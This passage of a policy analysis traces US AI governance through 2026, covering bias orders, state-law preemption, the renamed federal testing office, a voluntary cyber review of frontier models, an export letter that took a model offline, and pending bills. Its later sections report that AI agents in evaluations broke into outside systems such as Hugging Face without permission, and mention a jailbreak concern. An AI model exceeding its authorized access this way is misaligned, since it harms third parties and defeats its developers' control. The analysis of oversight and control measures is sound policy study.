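But this kind of bias has little to do with the kind that M-24-10 addressed. Trump's order is about what a chatbot tells its user, while M-24-10 was about how often a system makes mistakes that hurt people and whether some groups suffer more of them. The order would not apply to the benefits model in the earlier example, because it is not a language model. A language model could meet both of the order's conditions and still rank women's job applications too low.

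The two ideas can even conflict. A developer might find that its model associates certain names with crime and train it to stop. Civil rights groups would say this removes bias, but an official hostile to diversity programs might say it introduces bias. The developer could defend the change under the order, since a false association is also untruthful, but a cautious company might skip the correction rather than risk a dispute with a customer as large as the government.

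Trump had agencies put the rule into contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rule, the vendor may have to pay the cost of removing the model. He also told OMB to account for technical limits and to let vendors show compliance through documents such as the instructions they give a model, so the government would not normally need to see the model's weights. OMB issued its guidance, M-26-04, "Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles," on December 11, 2025 (GovContractFinder's *What does OMB's memoranda page actually confirm about federal AI guidance*).

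Agencies have meanwhile used AI against diversity programs. FedScoop found two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, that look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders on diversity programs. Such tools can affect someone's job or funding, so their errors deserve the same scrutiny as those of a model used in benefits decisions.

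In its AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, the administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its voluntary risk framework. If NIST removed only those references, the framework would keep its advice on managing "harmful bias" in AI, which is separate from its advice on having a diverse workforce. Congress also required NIST to address bias. Companies that use the framework could still test their systems for unequal errors, but they would have one less reason to consider whether the team that designs the tests is diverse.

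### State laws and Congress

Federal memoranda never protected people from private companies or state agencies. Congress had not acted, so states had begun to fill the gap. Colorado's 2024 law came closest to Biden's approach. It required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess their systems, tell people about adverse decisions and offer an appeal. An applicant turned down by a landlord's software would have had protections much like those in M-24-10.

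In his order of December 11, 2025, Trump argued that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination may force a model to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws.

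His argument about false results has some merit for predictions. If a lender's model is accurate and one group does default more often, the lender may have to give up some accuracy to approve both groups at the same rate. But a tool that penalizes the word "women's" is inaccurate, and fixing it makes its results truer. Rejecting an applicant is also a choice about how much risk to accept, not a statement of fact, and the law can bar the lender from using certain considerations in that choice.

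An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal law, and no federal law governs AI in general. Even without a court victory, the threat of a lawsuit and the loss of federal money can deter a state legislature from passing a new law.

Trump therefore also asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override state laws. He told them to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and states' own use of AI. The second exception would matter to the Medicaid client, since a state could still regulate the algorithms its agencies use to allocate home care, but it would not help someone whose employer or bank used a similar system.

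The administration released its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. NBot's *US Policy Tracker* (2026) summarizes it as a light-touch national approach that would replace a patchwork of state rules, with priorities including protections for children, intellectual property and speech. The summary does not list discrimination in decisions about people among those priorities. If Congress overrode laws like Colorado's without replacing them, applicants would have only general civil rights law, and the administration does not want to enforce the part of it most useful against algorithmic discrimination.

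The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, introduced in the House in December 2025, would prohibit companies from using algorithms that discriminate in important decisions, including those that discriminate only in their effects, and would let people sue. The Congressional Research Service cites it as an example of a bill that would require evaluation before deployment. It would make much of the Blueprint legally binding on private companies, which neither Biden's order nor M-24-10 did. Because it would be a statute, a later president could not revoke it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

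## What became of frontier-model oversight

By December 2026, neither a president nor Congress had restored the duty to report on powerful AI models. The government still examined them through a small testing office in the Commerce Department, which remained after Biden's order ended. In June 2026, Trump also gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading part in judging which models are dangerous. Developers take part in both efforts by agreement, and the public has learned less and less about what officials find.

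### A testing office under three names

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in her November 2023 London speech. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, the federal standards institute, to do much of the testing work that Biden had assigned to NIST in Executive Order 14110. Congress passed no law creating it. AISI could not block a model's release or inspect a company, so it could test only what developers chose to share.

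In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier developers. AISI and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and still published some results on the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

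The agreements let AISI's staff run their own tests, whereas the reporting duty in Section 4.2 of Biden's order gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only the results of companies' own tests. But no one could require a company to sign an agreement.

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, AISI lost its main instructions but kept its staff, its place in NIST and its two agreements. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulations had been imposed "under the guise of national security", though the office had never issued a regulation.

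Lutnick's new mission for the office kept much of the old one. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His examples did not include loss of human control, the third danger in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. For more competitive purposes, he also told the center to examine foreign AI systems for hidden flaws and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

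America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, gave CAISI more work. The center was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers and the agencies with the most expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It was also to look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and to keep the government's tests up to date. The plan told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for such work, and called for research into how models reach their outputs and how people can keep control of them. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, later described the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations". That description is accurate, but it omits that the administration had adopted much of AISI's testing program six months after revoking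 the order behind it.

In May 2026 the center signed agreements with more developers, which filled part of the gap in coverage left in 2024. The Rustproof's *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), a blog post, names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI cannot block a model's release, so the post is wrong to call it a "federal gatekeeper". If CAISI found that a model could help somebody make a pathogen, it could tell the developer and other officials, but the developer would decide what to do.

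### Military and intelligence uses

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had made AISI the main point of contact for developers who wanted the government to test their models. The NSA was to run classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department was to run classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

The memorandum also covered the government's use of AI in defense and intelligence, which OMB had excluded from M-24-10. A companion framework banned some uses, such as removing human control over a decision to launch nuclear weapons. It required safeguards for others, which it called "high-impact". OMB adopted that term for civilian agencies six months later.

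On June 5, 2026, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11). According to the Congressional Research Service, he directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law. He also told the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centers and AI technology, which could include joint testing and sharing threat information.

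The service's account does not mention Biden's memorandum, so it leaves open whether NSPM-11 formally replaced the memorandum. In practice, officials will follow the newer instructions where the two conflict. The status of Biden's outright bans is harder to settle. A requirement that a system be "controllable" and lawful is compatible with a ban on automated nuclear launch, but does not impose one. If the 2024 framework no longer applies, whatever replaced its list of forbidden uses should be at least as specific.

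### Why Trump signed an order on frontier models

Trump had spent 2025 removing what he called barriers to AI. His administration's attitude began to change in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On May 8, in Scaling Laws' podcast episode *Rapid Response* (2026), the hosts discussed this change with Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. They also discussed reported White House plans to vet frontier models before release, and the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to do so.

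The White House prepared an AI executive order for Trump to sign in late May and invited the heads of leading AI companies to attend, but he called off the signing. He said on May 21 that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein attributed the reversal to "a few last-minute calls" (*AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). They found it telling that the calls had stopped an order that already disclaimed any power to compel companies.

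Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also finds little difference between the two versions. But Trump cut the government's time with a model from 90 days in the abandoned draft to 30. This change mattered more than the similar wording suggests, because two months is a long time for a company racing its competitors.

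### How the review works

Most of the order deals with defense against cyberattacks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen government networks and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials could share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. He told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3, on frontier models, takes up less than a page.

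The process begins with classified benchmarking. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to develop tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

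Suppose a developer is training a model that seems good at finding software flaws. The developer would have to ask the government whether the model is covered, because the tests are secret. With Biden's threshold, it could have worked this out itself by multiplying a few numbers. If the NSA says the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals can get hold of the model.

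The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum and participation is voluntary, a company could provide its model for only a few hours, or not take part at all, and still be within the terms of the order. In the text published in the Federal Register, Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

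This design has two advantages over Biden's. It measures what a model can do rather than the computation used to train it, which addresses Sara Hooker's main objection to compute thresholds. A model of any size could qualify, but only if it had dangerous hacking skills. The government also gets to use the model, whereas Biden's officials would have received a description of it.

These choices also create weaknesses. Because officials rely on tests, they may learn about a covered model late in its training, and they learn nothing about planned training or how the developer protects its weights. The threshold is also secret, so outsiders cannot criticize it and would not know if the NSA set it so high that no model qualified.

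The Congressional Research Service is also concerned that thirty days may be too short to find the risks and that the criteria may be too narrow. Collecting details of the most powerful models and the flaws they have found also makes the government a more attractive target for spies. Trump provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

### A finished framework that nobody published

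The order left the details to a voluntary framework due on August 1. According to Hess (2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*), it was still unclear a few days before the deadline how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the process was really voluntary.

Officials finished the framework on time. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. On August 4 officials went through it with staff from large technology companies.

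Some of the policy's contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open models.

There is a practical case for exempting open models. They were less capable than the best closed models, and the White House could hardly expect a Chinese laboratory to submit one before release. The NSA can also download and test an open model after release, but by then little can be done about the results because the developer cannot take the weights back. Early review would therefore be most useful for a very capable open model from an American company, which the leaked version of the framework exempts. It would make more sense to apply the same capability test to every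 American model, open or closed.

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. Officials had generally not included smaller and open-source developers in the previews, and the coalition argued that secrecy would entrench the largest laboratories. A startup cannot prepare for requirements it has not seen, and its biggest competitors have already read them. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework on September 10.

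Keeping the benchmarks secret is easy to justify, since a detailed test of hacking skills would help hackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the procedure, because attackers can't use a company's deadlines, the protection for its trade secrets or its right to dispute a finding. BIS published all of these details in 2024 for its proposed reporting rule, and companies responded by pointing out several mistakes.

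### The week Claude Fable went offline

Events in June 2026 gave developers a reason to doubt that cooperation was optional. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) calls the most powerful model in the world at the time. The model was offline by Friday, after BIS sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to it. Schneider writes that the apparent triggers were concern about a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

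BIS used an "is-informed" letter, in which the bureau tells one company that it needs a license to export a particular item, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. In 2022 it used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, some weeks before it issued general rules. Export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of users cannot easily check all their nationalities, which probably explains why Americans also lost access to the model under an order about foreigners.

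Ten days after refusing to create a licensing requirement for new models, the administration in effect imposed one on a single model. This did not contradict the order, because Trump had written that nothing "in this section" authorized licensing, and BIS relied on export law instead. But the promise was narrower than it looked, since it did not rule out licensing under other laws.

It is debatable whether export law reaches this far. BIS advised in 2009 that letting foreign customers use computing power over the internet is not in itself an export, and Anthropic might have argued that providing a chatbot's answers is similar. But it would have struggled to get a hearing, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge an agency's decisions. By contrast, companies were able to comment on Biden's reporting rule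 and could have sued over it once it was final.

The suspension may have been justified, but outsiders cannot tell because BIS did not publish its letter or its evidence. If a model with strong hacking skills had a serious flaw in its safeguards, taking it down for a time was sensible, and neither a voluntary review nor Biden's reporting duty could have guaranteed its removal. Schneider's guest, Chris McGuire, found the priorities strange. He said Canadians had lost access to American models while loopholes still allowed China to get the chips used to make such models.

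Since the suspension, a developer that declines a review under the voluntary framework has to consider that Commerce can shut down its product by letter. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply. It might make them more willing to take part, though more from fear of a shutdown than from trust.

### "Super intelligence" and an accord

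In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished its framework only weeks after such breaches. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, and by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission.

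These incidents did not fit the June order very well. Trump had designed the review to find out whether a model could attack a network if a criminal asked it to, but no criminal was involved in the summer's incidents. The models went beyond what their developers intended, which is closer to the loss of human control that Biden had listed in 2023. A test of hacking skill can show how much damage such a model could do, but not how likely it is to act without permission.

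On September 29, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). A White House fact sheet also describes the order as replacing one term with another.

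The change in terminology places no duty on developers. Existing statutes still use "artificial intelligence", and Trump asked Congress to amend them. The new term, "superintelligence", could cause some confusion because researchers use it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Federal officials now have reason to apply it to the Department of Veterans Affairs' health-risk score, which uses ordinary logistic regression.

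The other document was an accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carries a news agency report quoting much of the text, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking;
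- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is better designed in one respect than the promises companies made to Biden in 2023. Outsiders could check those promises only against public evidence, whereas an auditor with access to a company's systems could find out much more. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, another internal team would not have helped much, but a board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor might have.

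The accord is also narrower than the companies' 2023 commitments, in which they agreed to test for bias and discrimination and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. The accord's four layers include neither. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the government and the public have to trust the board to act on the findings. The companies also choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor that wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient.

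The accord created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and thought the companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

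The Commerce Department's testing office got its third name that autumn, and by November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, says the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the same story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

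A president is entitled to know what his officials find, but staff who answer to a political office may hesitate to report embarrassing results plainly. The White House had just presented its accord with the largest developers as a success, and a test showing that one of their models was dangerous would embarrass it. Publishing test results would be the best protection against such hesitation, as it was when AISI reported on Claude and o1 in 2024.

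### The two orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Executive Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above a published threshold, or a very large computing cluster | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Duty | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days |
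| Authority | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority over agencies; no specific statute cited |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and similar risks | Cyberattacks |
| Receiving agency | Commerce Department, through BIS | The NSA decides which models are covered; the Treasury, NSA and CISA lead the framework |
| Publicity | Public thresholds and proposed rule; confidential reports | Classified benchmarks; framework unpublished as of September 10, 2026 |

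Observers have read the 2026 order differently. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* treats it as a fundamental change from a hands-off approach, which would mean that Trump brought back a version of the policy he had revoked. He did come to accept that policy's premise that the government needs to know about dangerous models before everyone else gets them. But the table shows that his order restored little of section 4.2. It left out the legal duty and the reports on planned training, weights and computing clusters. The order has much more in common with AISI's 2024 agreements, which were still in place and were also voluntary and gave officials access to models before release.

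The Congressional Research Service sees more continuity, describing the order as part of a long federal preference for voluntary tests and partnerships, with a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. This is the most accurate description of the order's text, which never mentions biological weapons. It is less accurate for the administration's policy as a whole, because CAISI's mission and the September accord both include biological and chemical risks.

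Frazier and Rozenshtein's title suggests that the real policy is informal control, through calls and private pressure. Much evidence supports this. Calls apparently stopped the order in May, and another call may have helped to take Claude Fable offline in June. Large companies saw the framework while others did not, and the testing center's staff report informally to the White House. Law also played a part, since BIS used a powerful statute against Anthropic, but there was no published rule that a company could read in advance and challenge afterwards.

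On paper, Trump's policy is a narrow, voluntary review of models' hacking skills. In practice, the government can do considerably more to a developer than Biden's order allowed, but it has not explained when it will. This arrangement may suit officials who want to react quickly to a technology that surprises them every few months, but it is a poor one for everyone else, including cautious developers that want to know what would count as safe enough. It also depends heavily on who is in the White House and who has access to them.

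### Frontier bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. By July 2026, members had a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Congressional Research Service describes as covering transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. Stronger proposals followed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three that were before Congress or circulating there in early December.

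| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against other people |

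All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Even the mildest therefore goes further than section 4.2, which gave Commerce no power to stop a release. None would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would create the kind of preclearance that Trump ruled out in June. The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to the summer's incidents, because it would make a developer pay for the damage if its agents broke into another company's systems, even if the developer did not intend the break-in. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.

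In October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. This requirement would protect a company from a repeat of June, when a letter was enough to block a model. It might also protect a dangerous model, because the evidence for frontier risks consists mostly of forecasts, which rarely prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

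Any of these bills that has not passed by January 2027 will have to start again in a new Congress with a Democratic majority. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wants that Congress to set AI safety standards and focus more on consumer protection. Trump can still veto whatever it passes, and in September he preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Trump signed it in the summer of 2027, they would begin only around the end of his term in January 2029.
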